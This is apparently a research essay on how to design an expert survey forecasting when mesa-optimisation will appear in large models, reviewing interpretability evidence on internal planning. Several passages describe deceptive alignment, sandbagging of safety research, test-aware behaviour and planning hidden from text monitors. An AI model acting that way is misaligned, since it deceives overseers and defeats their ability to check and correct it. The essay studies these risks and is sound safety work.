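# Asking experts when mesa-optimisation will appear in large models: survey design, respondents and use of the answers

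## Mesa-optimisation and the question of when it will appear

Mesa-optimisation occurs when a machine-learning model, produced by an optimisation process, performs optimisation itself when it runs. It matters to AI safety because the model could optimise for something other than the objective its developers trained it on. Researchers disagree about whether large models already perform mesa-optimisation and, if not, when they will. Asking experts structured questions is one way to turn that disagreement into probabilities that people planning research can use.

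### Training as a search

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To set them, developers choose a numerical measure of performance and run a training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent. The algorithm runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce it, makes those changes and repeats the process with the next batch. Each combination of parameter values amounts to a different program, so training is a search through an enormous space of programs for one that scores well.

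The score depends on the program's outputs and barely constrains how the program computes them. A network that plays chess well might rely on a huge number of rules of thumb about positions. Or it might generate candidate moves, estimate where each one leads and pick the best, in which case the search over programs has found a program that itself performs a search.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named this possibility and introduced most of its vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches a space of outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. The training algorithm is the base optimiser, and the criterion it uses to select among models is the base objective. If the resulting model is also an optimiser, it is a mesa-optimiser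 (from a Greek prefix for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to select among its own outputs is the mesa-objective. No one specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever internal criterion happened to produce good scores in training.

The simplest example in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is a maze. The base objective gives one point for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. A model that searches for routes to doors and a model that searches for routes to red things will therefore earn identical scores in training. If both are then placed in a maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the first will go to a door and the second will go, just as skilfully, to a red object.

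The definition concerns a system's internal workings, not how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did the optimising. A very capable network could also work without such a search. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was mostly a collection of heuristics with no coherent internal objective, even though it looked like it was trying to win.

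### Why training might favour models that search

Training does not favour mesa-optimisers on tasks that simpler programs can do equally well. For example, a program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following a few fixed rules. But the best chess and Go programs of 2019 relied on a hand-written tree search, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play well without one would plausibly have to learn something similar.

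Their explanation is variety, and they set it out in a toy model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total of P bits of optimisation power, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Building a model that can do x bits of search each time it runs costs f(x) of that total. The remainder goes into tuning fixed responses, and has to stretch across all N situations. The optimisation brought to bear on any one situation is then

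(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x, figures chosen only for illustration, then with two kinds of situation, putting everything into fixed responses yields 500 bits for each and putting everything into search yields 100, so fixed responses do better. With a hundred kinds of situation, fixed responses yield 10 bits each and search still yields 100. In general, an extra bit of search is worth having whenever training needs fewer than N bits to produce it. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the model rests on questionable simplifications. The weakest is probably the assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy, since a heuristic learned in one situation often works in many others, which shrinks the effective N.

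Compression may also favour mesa-optimisation, because training methods tend to favour simple models and a search procedure can be a short description of very complicated behaviour. Listing every turn in one long maze takes more space than stating a general method for solving mazes, so a strong enough pressure towards simplicity could produce a general solver even from a single training maze. The paper also suggests that predicting people may encourage mesa-optimisation, because people often act as optimisers and a model that can represent their reasoning could reuse the same machinery. This is directly relevant to language models, which learn from text that people wrote.

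The training method matters as well as the task. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and a half-built search algorithm may not improve performance at all, so training might never find a mesa-optimiser even if one would score very well. Finding one is easier with larger models and models with memory. Penalising running time makes mesa-optimisation less likely, because search is slow. On AXRP, Hubinger compared search, which is compact but has to work out each answer, with a lookup table, which answers quickly but needs an entry for every case. He expected more computation, both in training and at the time of use, to make mesa-optimisation more likely. Today's leading models use far more computation per answer than those of 2021, often by writing out long intermediate reasoning, so by his argument the likelihood should have risen.

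Hubinger and colleagues called their own work speculative. The compression argument depends on how simple a search procedure is when described in the weights of a real network, and Hubinger said on AXRP that he did not know this. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a later essay, treats the 2019 arguments as illustrations and objects to critics who stop at refuting them. It argues that refuting one account of how misaligned mesa-optimisers arise does not show that they will not arise, and that nobody knows how to rule them out. Hubinger's caution and the essay's objection both seem right, and they leave a forecaster with reasons to take the possibility seriously but almost nothing from which to derive a date.

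### Why a mismatch of objectives would be dangerous

Developers face two alignment problems once a model has an objective of its own. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the developers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. The model that heads for red objects is a failure of inner alignment, since there was nothing wrong with rewarding it for reaching doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere. They expect this to be the usual case, because many objectives fit any given set of training data and only a few of them would agree with the base objective everywhere.

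An ordinary model tends to perform badly in an unfamiliar setting, but a pseudo-aligned mesa-optimiser could remain competent there while pursuing the wrong objective.

The most worrying variant is deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different objective scores well in training because scoring well serves that objective. The paper illustrates it with a robot on a three-by-three grid, run five times. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. After each of the first two runs, training corrects the model if the robot did not go to A. The parameters are fixed for the last three runs. If the robot heads for B during training, it reaches B only once, because the correction sends it to A from then on. If it goes to A in both training runs, it can go to B in the remaining three. The policy that best serves the mesa-objective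 therefore looks perfectly aligned throughout training.

Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The mesa-objective must extend beyond the next parameter update, the model must represent that training is selecting for a particular base objective, and it must expect the threat of correction to end eventually. They distinguish whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and an expert could reasonably doubt any of them.

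### Three readings of the claim

Usage has loosened since 2019. MIT's *Week 3*, a session outline from a university course, describes inner alignment as a matter of whether a model's real goals agree with its training objective, and the description does not mention internal search. Anyone asking experts about mesa-optimisation has to separate at least three claims:

- **In-context-learning sense:** while processing its input, the model runs something like an optimisation algorithm that fits a predictor to that input.
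- **Planning sense:** the model internally compares candidate actions or outputs by some criterion and chooses among them.
- **Divergent-objective sense:** the model plans internally, and its criterion is stable across contexts and differs from the base objective.

Differences in how experts define mesa-optimisation could affect their answers more than any real difference of opinion. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, and *Modeling risks from learned optimization*, a post that maps the debate, left open whether this made GPT-3 a mesa-optimiser. One expert might say that mesa-optimisation arrived years ago and another that it may never come, even if they agree about every experiment so far on the inner workings of models.

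### Why ask for a date

Researchers cannot tell from good behaviour in training which objective a model has, or whether it has one, so detecting mesa-optimisation requires examining the model's internal computation, which is the subject of interpretability research. Hubinger was asked on the AXRP podcast how often trained networks are mesa-optimisers, and replied "I have no idea". He guessed that most were not, but pointed out that nobody could look inside a model and tell whether it was searching.

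Tools of this kind take years to build. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records the views of eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on a list of arguments by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that advanced AI would end in disaster. One member wrote that interpretability had advanced more than they expected in 2017 but was still far from explaining most of what happens inside a network. Another thought better understanding was achievable but was mainly unsure whether it would come in time.

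Whether a safeguard is ready "in time" depends on when mesa-optimisation appears. If mesa-optimisation in the divergent-objective sense is likely within three years, a detection method that takes six years to develop will arrive too late, and it makes more sense to fund cruder safeguards now. If it is unlikely within twenty years, there is time for slower and more fundamental work.

### Expert elicitation, degrees of belief and calibration

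There is no record of earlier cases of mesa-optimisation, so historical frequencies cannot be used to estimate when it will appear. Other fields with this difficulty, such as nuclear safety, use expert elicitation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) defines this as a set of formalised methods for extracting and aggregating expert judgements to produce probabilities and quantify uncertainty, and describes it as costly and slow but invaluable where data are scarce. Its formality distinguishes it from an opinion poll. The organisers fix the wording, the order of the steps and the rule for combining answers, so that others can inspect and criticise them.

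A probability elicited from an expert expresses a degree of belief rather than a frequency. An expert who gives a 30% chance that mesa-optimisation will appear by 2030 would be roughly indifferent between a prize that depends on this event and the same prize for drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which uses elicitation to estimate how much language models add to particular risks, similarly treats an expert's confidence interval as reflecting the limits of that expert's knowledge rather than natural variation in the quantity itself. A full answer about timing is a series of such probabilities for successive years, with some probability left over for "never".

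Degrees of belief can still be good or bad, and calibration is one test of them. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that, on a selected set of questions, a simulated expert panel made of language models gave better calibrated probabilities than the forecasting site Metaculus. Calibration is not enough, since someone who gives the long-run average every time can be perfectly calibrated and tell us nothing about the case at hand. Measuring it also takes many answers. Mesa-optimisation will appear for the first time at most once, and the outcome will not show whether 30% was a sensible figure, so evidence about an expert's calibration has to come from other questions.

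### Earlier attempts to ask

No published survey devoted to when mesa-optimisation will appear in large models seems to exist. Several projects have come close.

The DeepMind exercise comes closest to a survey on this question. Among the arguments that drew the most agreement was Yudkowsky's strong version of inner misalignment, which holds that training on even a simple and exact objective does not produce internal optimisation towards it. One respondent partly disagreed, accepting that inner alignment does not happen automatically but finding the claim as stated more false than true. The exercise recorded agreement and disagreement but no dates or probabilities, and eight colleagues from one team are a narrow sample. Its organisers also noticed that people often accepted an argument as stated but disputed how much it mattered for risk, and wished they had scored agreement and importance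 separately.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted. Of these, 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. These statements are close to the divergent-objective sense of mesa-optimisation, but a model could have such drives without internal search, and neither statement gives a date. None of Field's nine statements was about mesa-optimisation, and it was not one of the eight technical concepts he asked respondents whether they knew.

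Other projects did not cover mesa-optimisation. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 safety experts and deliberately avoided the details of particular technical concepts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters about mass-casualty catastrophes, losses from cybercrime and government restrictions on model releases, all of which an observer can check without examining a model's internals.

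*Modeling risks from learned optimization* breaks the question down in the most detail. It treats an inner alignment failure in highly capable AI as a chain of four conditions: the system contains a mesa-optimiser, the mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned, the pseudo-alignment is not safe enough, and people fail to stop deployment. The post describes what each condition depends on but reports no experts' probabilities for any of them. It is part of a wider project, Modeling Transformative AI Risk, which used "will mesa-optimizers emerge" as its example of a question that experts cannot usefully answer until they agree on what the term means.

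## What has been found inside trained models so far

The question "when will mesa-optimisation appear?" is about the past or the future, depending on what researchers have already found inside trained models. Researchers look for mesa-optimisation in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. One common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some fact from the activations, such as a game-playing network's next move. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

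### Fitting a predictor to the input

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. An attention layer computes three more vectors from each token's vector, called its key, value and query. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and adds up those tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query well.

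This operation can compute the same result as a step of gradient descent. Suppose the input contains two examples, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and asks for the output for 4. One way to answer is to fit y = wx by gradient descent on the squared error. If w starts at zero, the first step adds the learning rate times input times output for each example. With a learning rate of 0.2, w becomes 0.2 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 3, so the prediction for 4 is 12.

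An attention layer can get the same answer without calculating w, by doing the same calculation in a different order. The example inputs are the keys, the example outputs are the values, and 4 is the query. Multiplying the query by each key gives 4 and 8. Weighting the values by these numbers gives 4×3 + 8×6 = 60, and scaling by 0.2 gives 12.

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, set out the general version. Leaving aside the factors that let a layer forget old tokens, a linear attention layer keeps a matrix Φ that maps keys to values, and updates it at each token t:

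Φ(t) = Φ(t−1) + β v kᵀ

Here v and k are the new token's value and key, and β sets the size of the update. The layer's output is Φ times the query. The same formula describes one step of gradient descent, with learning rate β, on the loss −vᵀΦk, which falls as the matrix's prediction Φk lines up with v. If the loss is instead the squared error ½‖v − Φk‖², the update becomes

Φ(t) = Φ(t−1) + β (v − Φ(t−1)k) kᵀ

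and changes the matrix only as far as its prediction was wrong. A model with such layers therefore trains a small linear model on its own input while it runs.

The derivation leaves out the softmax, a step in standard transformers that rescales the attention weights to sum to one, so it is exact for linear attention but only suggestive for the models most people use. In 2023 an overlapping team, also led by Johannes von Oswald, argued in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* that transformers learn to do linear regression on the data in their input, and so mesa-optimise the regression loss. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, accept this as a description but point out that it is not agentic behaviour.

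MesaNet builds the operation into its layers, each of which finds the matrix that minimises the squared error over the whole input so far, plus a penalty on large entries, instead of taking one gradient step per token. In the example above, ignoring the penalty, that means dividing the sum of input times output (15) by the sum of squared inputs (5), which gives w = 3 with no learning rate to choose. The layer does the equivalent calculation for matrices with an iterative solver, which can run for longer on inputs that need it. Von Oswald and colleagues trained versions with up to a billion parameters. These predicted held-out text better than several rival designs and than transformers with the same basic architecture, but were worse than transformers at recalling details from the input.

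MesaNet is hard to classify under the definition of mesa-optimisation that Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019. It is a trained model that optimises when it runs, but its engineers chose the optimiser and the squared-error objective, and training determined only what goes into them. An expert could call it mesa-optimisation or ordinary engineering. The label matters little for safety, since the objective is to fit a predictor to the current text and the predictor disappears when the text ends.

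### A network that plans in Sokoban

The best evidence for the planning sense comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network design for this game, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. The network learns from rewards for solving levels, without being given a simulator of the game or a search procedure. The version that later researchers studied has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move. It is very small. The block that turns the last layer into a move has about 0.8 million parameters, whereas the language models discussed below have between 0.6 billion and 70 billion.

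The DRC network behaves as if it plans. For instance, it solves more levels if it gets extra time to compute before its first move. But good heuristics might also produce this behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues examined the network's internals in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They counted a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

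The researchers first trained probes to predict, from the activations at a single square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. The predictions formed connected routes between boxes and targets when drawn on the board, and these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate as the network kept computing.

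They then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never goes here" to the activations at the squares of the short route, and its vector for the direction leading along the long route to the activations at the start of that route. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with about 30% when they added random vectors of similar size. Rerouting a box was harder and succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. The evidence for the second requirement, evaluation, was weaker and consisted mainly of examples in which a predicted route ran into a problem and then changed.

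Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the missing mechanism in a network of the same design. They could read the planned routes without probes, because 59 of the 96 channels hold them directly. One channel, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%.

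The network builds its plan in several stages:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target as the beginnings of routes.
2. Its weights extend each route one square at a time, and turn only when the route cannot continue straight.
3. Walls produce negative activations. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the one with the stronger activation remains.

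Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's activations and weights. When they forced the activations at a wall to be positive, the network stopped backtracking and instead planned a route straight through the wall. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards (including the border walls) solved a 40-by-40 level. The main components also appeared in four other networks they trained separately.

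The researchers conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. They also identify something like its objective. The strength of a route's activation roughly measures how good the route is, and this measure differs from the training reward. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, but the activations do not decline as a route gets longer. The network favours short routes only because they connect box and target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

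The network represents alternatives, discards those that fail and selects among the rest, which is what the planning sense requires. Routes only compete square by square, so no part of the network scores complete plans against an explicit objective. A strict reading of the 2019 definition could exclude the network for that reason, but that seems too strict. There is more reason to doubt that the result extends to language models. Sokoban demands planning, and a network that runs the same layers repeatedly suits an algorithm that repeats the same step, whereas a transformer normally runs each layer once per token.

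### Planning inside language models

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey reported the first causal evidence of planning in a language model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began writing the second line. When the researchers altered this representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

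In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turned this result into a two-part test for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it. They consider probes insufficient to show planning, since a probe could predict the future output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the program does no planning.

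Their simplest task asks for the next word after "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct word is "an" because "accountant" comes next. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. They found a representation of "accountant" in the largest model that raised the probability of "an", and removing it made "an" less likely. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models often failed, but multiplying the activation of the same kind of representation by five improved their answers considerably.

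This is planning one word ahead. In couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen saw little sign that the models prepared for the rhyme earlier in the line.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared models from three families with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes at the line break of a couplet could predict the rhyme before the model began the second line, and did so better in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time, although with only five pairs of prompts the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. In every other model it had almost no effect. Those models kept drawing on the last word of the first line while they wrote the second, and did not use the rhyme information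 at the line break. Relying on probes alone would therefore have greatly overestimated how many of the models plan the rhyme in advance.

An earlier paper, *What's the plan?* (2026), reports implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disagree partly about what counts as planning. That paper accepts a representation of the rhyme family at the end of the first line, if it also shapes the words that lead to the rhyme. Ma and Rui ask whether the model has moved the information to a new place from which it steers the second line. The findings also conflict, since Hanna and Ameisen looked for backward planning in couplets and found hardly any. None of this work shows a model comparing several candidate endings and picking the best. It shows that some models represent a future word and write towards it, which is less than the planning sense requires.

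In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a broader study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They averaged over a thousand prompts to remove effects specific to one context. Reading the activations along these directions gives a list of words that the model is in a position to say but may never produce. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers suppressed this part of the activations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

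In a commentary on the study, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) stress that neither the architecture nor the training explicitly required such a workspace. They think it emerged because it is useful for flexible planning. If they are right, training tends to produce some of what planning needs. However, we cannot tell from a list of active words whether the model is weighing them against each other, and the method misses any concept that takes more than one token to name.

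### Can transformers learn to search?

Theorists have also studied mesa-optimisation in the planning sense, asking whether training could produce a search algorithm in a transformer at all. The 2019 arguments left this open, because a partly built search algorithm may not improve the model's performance.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn to search in a simple setting. The model has to find a goal hidden at the end of one branch of a tree. Its input consists only of its current position, whether that position is a dead end, and its past actions, and it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Training produces depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and, if that fails, returns to the last junction with an untried branch. One part of the model records the branches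 already tried, and another detects failure and triggers the return.

Training on shallow trees first lets the model learn a search algorithm in stages. On trees one level deep, it already earns rewards for returning from a dead end and for not repeating a choice. Training on trees two levels deep then combines these skills, and the resulting algorithm also works on deeper trees. The proof applies to a simplified transformer with most of its attention weights fixed at zero, so it shows that such learning is possible but does not show that it is common.

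Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied how much a transformer can search with a given number of layers. Two layers are enough for efficient depth-first search on a network of connected points, and gradient-based training can find this solution if the training data are suitable. With k layers, where k is at least three, the model can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before choosing a branch, because each added layer doubles the distance that its representations cover. That is two steps with three layers and 129 with ten. By this formula, today's language models have enough layers to look many steps ahead, but the proof that training finds the solution covers only the two-layer case.

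Ordinary language models do not necessarily search well. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch to imitate several search algorithms, and these models had some success on longer searches and deeper trees than those in training. But Qwen3-8B, a small language model from 2025, did no better than choosing at random among the unexplored options, and it did worse with its reasoning mode switched on. Fine-tuning it on records of searches helped considerably. These results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable, but they suggest that how well a model searches depends on whether its training rewarded searching.

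### Search written out in text

In Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer model, most of the search takes place outside the network. The model outputs each point it visits as a token, then uses this record to select the next point. Reasoning models do something similar in ordinary language when they try an approach, detect that it fails and try another. Experts could easily disagree about whether this is mesa-optimisation.

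There is a good case for counting step-by-step written reasoning as mesa-optimisation. The trained weights determine every step, the model learned the procedure in training, and the final answer depends on alternatives that the model considered and rejected. Bush and colleagues compare the revised plans in their Sokoban network with the self-correction in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025. Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, also count such reasoning. They describe a range with language models that think step by step at the lower end, models that plan with a scratchpad or database in the middle, and systems that simulate large parts of the world and search over the results at the upper end. They think catastrophic risk depends on how far ahead a system can plan.

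The case against counting written search as mesa-optimisation is that the 2019 definition concerns search inside the system, and the worry behind it was partly about search that nobody can see. Developers can read and monitor written search. Hanna and Ameisen separate written planning from internal planning because planning that stays in the activations could let a model scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

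However, the readable text may not show everything the model is computing. In Anthropic's safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the internal readout even when the model's output mentioned nothing of the kind. Written search also reveals little about a model's own objective, because the search criterion usually comes from the prompt and changes with the task. It seems best to treat written search as planning by the combined system of model and text, and to record it separately from planning in the activations. Experts who count written search will say that large models met the planning sense of mesa-optimisation by 2025, while those who don't may say that this has not happened yet.

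### Why there may be no separate optimiser to find

Hobbhahn and Peigné expect that transformers contain no component that could be called "the optimiser", although researchers sometimes speak of finding one inside a network. They compare a transformer to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to work through a tree of possibilities and relies on intuitions shaped by years of such analysis. The decision is a product of that earlier optimisation and approximates its results, but the grandmaster is hardly optimising during that second.

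One argument that transformers are unlikely to learn a single general search algorithm is based on their architecture. A search algorithm repeats one operation many times, but a transformer cannot return to an earlier layer while processing a token. It would need a copy of the operation in layer after layer, which would take up space that it could use for heuristics. On this argument, transformers should learn a mixture of heuristics and fragments of search that differs for each task. A model that plays both chess and Go should use different circuits for the two games, even though one search algorithm could handle both.

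The space argument is not decisive. If a general search step helps with very many tasks, copying it into several layers could be worth the space. The Sokoban network also contains a fairly clean planning algorithm, but it reuses its layers, and Hobbhahn and Peigné said in advance that their reasoning would need revision for such networks.

The findings in language models mostly support them. Hanna and Ameisen report that the representation of "accountant" that leads the model to write "an" seems to be its general representation of that word, not part of any planning machinery. Ma and Rui traced most of the rhyme transfer in Gemma-3-27B to a small circuit for one job, made up of five attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer). Anthropic's workspace is more general, but it is a shared place for intermediate results, not a search procedure.

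Failing to find an optimiser module is therefore weak evidence that a model does not optimise. A tool that recognises the Sokoban algorithm may also be useless on a language model. A more promising approach is to test for the function by finding a representation of a possible goal, changing it, and checking whether the steps leading up to the goal change to match. This can show that planning controls some part of a model's behaviour even if heuristics control the rest. If Hobbhahn and Peigné are right, the part that planning controls will grow gradually as models improve, and there will be no moment at which mesa-optimisation begins. They find this somewhat reassuring, because it would give researchers time to study weak forms before strong ones arrive.

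### Misbehaviour and internal objectives

Misbehaviour alone cannot show that a model is a mesa-optimiser in the divergent-objective sense, because it does not establish that the model searches internally or chooses by a stable criterion.

In a hypothetical case, a model does worse work on coding tasks that its instructions describe as safety research than on matched tasks described as capabilities research, and it does not disclose the difference.

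One explanation is that the model has an objective of its own and plans to obstruct work that threatens it. But training may also have taught the model to put less effort into requests that resemble misuse, including some safety research, such as teaching models to evade monitors. A learned association between such requests and low effort could then explain the scores without any search or objective. Several partial causes may also have combined. All of these explanations predict the same scores. To separate them, researchers would have to find the representation that lowers the model's effort, see whether it also controls decisions in unrelated tasks, and check whether the model selects its actions by their effect on some outcome.

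Anthropic's workspace study examined the internals of two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The readout included "reward" and "bias" in a model that catered to the biases of the system that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that wrote malicious code. These words show that each model represents something about what it is doing, which its behaviour alone does not reveal. They do not show that either model compares alternatives. Because the researchers produced the misbehaviour on purpose, neither case shows how often ordinary training produces it.

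In the same study, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared inside the model during a safety test, and removing them could bring out malicious behaviour that had not been visible before. Good conduct in a test may therefore depend on the model representing that it is in a test, which makes it harder to infer a stable criterion from its behaviour. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its conduct improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the ethical concepts from its workspace largely undid the improvement. This suggests that a concept resembling a value can influence what a language model does, but it is unknown whether such a concept ever serves as the standard by which the model chooses between plans.

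The Sokoban network is the only case in this section in which researchers have identified both the planning and the measure that guides it. That measure differs from the training reward, but the difference is harmless and limited to a single game. Making a comparable claim about a language model would involve a further difficulty, because developers train these models first to predict text and then on a series of different rewards. It therefore isn't clear what the base objective is, or what would count as differing from it.

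### Where each sense stands in late 2026

Mesa-optimisation in the in-context-learning sense already exists. Researchers have described exactly how linear attention layers do it, and have built working language models with a billion parameters that do it by design. No one has yet shown that the largest standard transformers rely on the same process when they learn from examples in ordinary text. Most experts who accept this sense of the term should give a date in the past.

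At least one small network performs mesa-optimisation in the sense of planning. Researchers understand most of its algorithm and can redirect its plan. Language models can represent a future word and prepare for it, and large ones can search competently by writing out the steps. Nobody has yet shown a language model comparing candidate actions in its activations. Experts who agree about these results could still date the appearance of mesa-optimisation in large models to 2025 or to several years from now.

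Some evidence on the divergent-objective sense comes from models that researchers trained to misbehave, whose activations partly reveal what they are doing. Researchers have not shown that any language model contains a stable criterion that selects among plans and differs from what training rewarded. For this sense, "when" does refer to the future, or to something that has already happened but that no one has been able to show.

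## Writing a question that evidence can settle

If a survey asks whether mesa-optimisation "will appear in large models", each expert has to decide what counts. Organisers can settle this in advance with resolution criteria, which are written rules stating what evidence would make the answer yes or no, by what date, and who judges it. The forecasting site Metaculus aims for questions that make clear to every reader, both before and after the event, which outcomes count. To meet that standard, the organisers of a survey on mesa-optimisation must specify what the claim means, which class of models it covers, the standard of evidence, the dates and the judge.

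### Sense, models and evidence

The question should describe the intended sense of "mesa-optimisation" without using the term. An expert who reads that a model "compares two courses of action before writing out either" is less likely to substitute their own definition.

"Large models" needs a threshold that someone can check. Parameter counts are simple, but developers of leading models often keep them secret, and the counts don't reflect how long a model trained. The number of arithmetic operations in training reflects both model size and training length. A common rule of thumb is that this number equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A threshold of 10²⁵ would exclude such a model and the open models that researchers have used for most of their published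 work on planning. A threshold of 10²⁴ would include it and still exclude the Sokoban network and the billion-parameter MesaNet.

A fixed threshold gets easier to reach as computing becomes cheaper, so by 2035 it may include models that nobody would then call large. Organisers could instead use a moving threshold, such as one hundredth of the computing used in the largest training run to date, but that depends on figures companies may not publish. The fixed threshold seems the smaller problem for a question about first appearance, because the first case will probably come from a model near the frontier.

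Probes alone are not enough evidence. Researchers should have to redirect the model's behaviour by changing its activations, and succeed more often than with random changes of the same size. A second team should also have to repeat the result. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the recent history of interpretability, reports that different teams who mapped the same AI got different results, and that methods which had worked on simplified models failed on real ones.

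### Appearance and demonstration

A large model could plan internally for years before anyone showed that it did. The date of appearance and the date of demonstration are therefore separate quantities, and the criteria must make clear which one the forecast concerns. Call the year of appearance A and the delay until demonstration D. Demonstration happens in year A + D, and D can't be negative, so

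P(demonstration by year t) = P(A + D ≤ t) ≤ P(A ≤ t)

The gap can be wide. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that some large model plans internally by the end of 2027, 50% by 2029 and 60% by 2030. The expert also thinks that researchers will need one year to show it (30% likely), will need three years (30%) or will never manage it (40%), whenever it appears. The chance of a demonstration by the end of 2030 is then

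0.3 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 24%

A colleague who thinks mesa-optimisation has only a 24% chance of appearing by 2030, but expects it to be demonstrated as soon as it appears, would give the same answer. A question about demonstration would therefore hide their sharp disagreement about whether models will plan.

Demonstration also depends on how hard people look. More money for interpretability research shortens D without changing A, so a forecast of demonstration is partly a forecast of funding. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) faced a similar difficulty in their surveys for the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, and told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to do so. One could similarly ask whether a well-funded team with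 full access to a model would find planning in it within a year. Experts could answer this question, but nobody could score their answers unless such a team did the work.

A practical compromise is to set one deadline for the model's release and a later one for the evidence. In the example above, a release deadline of 2030 and an evidence deadline of 2033 raise the probability of a yes from 24% to 36%, because they allow for the three-year delay. The remaining gap to 60% comes from the 40% chance the expert assigns to nobody ever demonstrating the mesa-optimisation.

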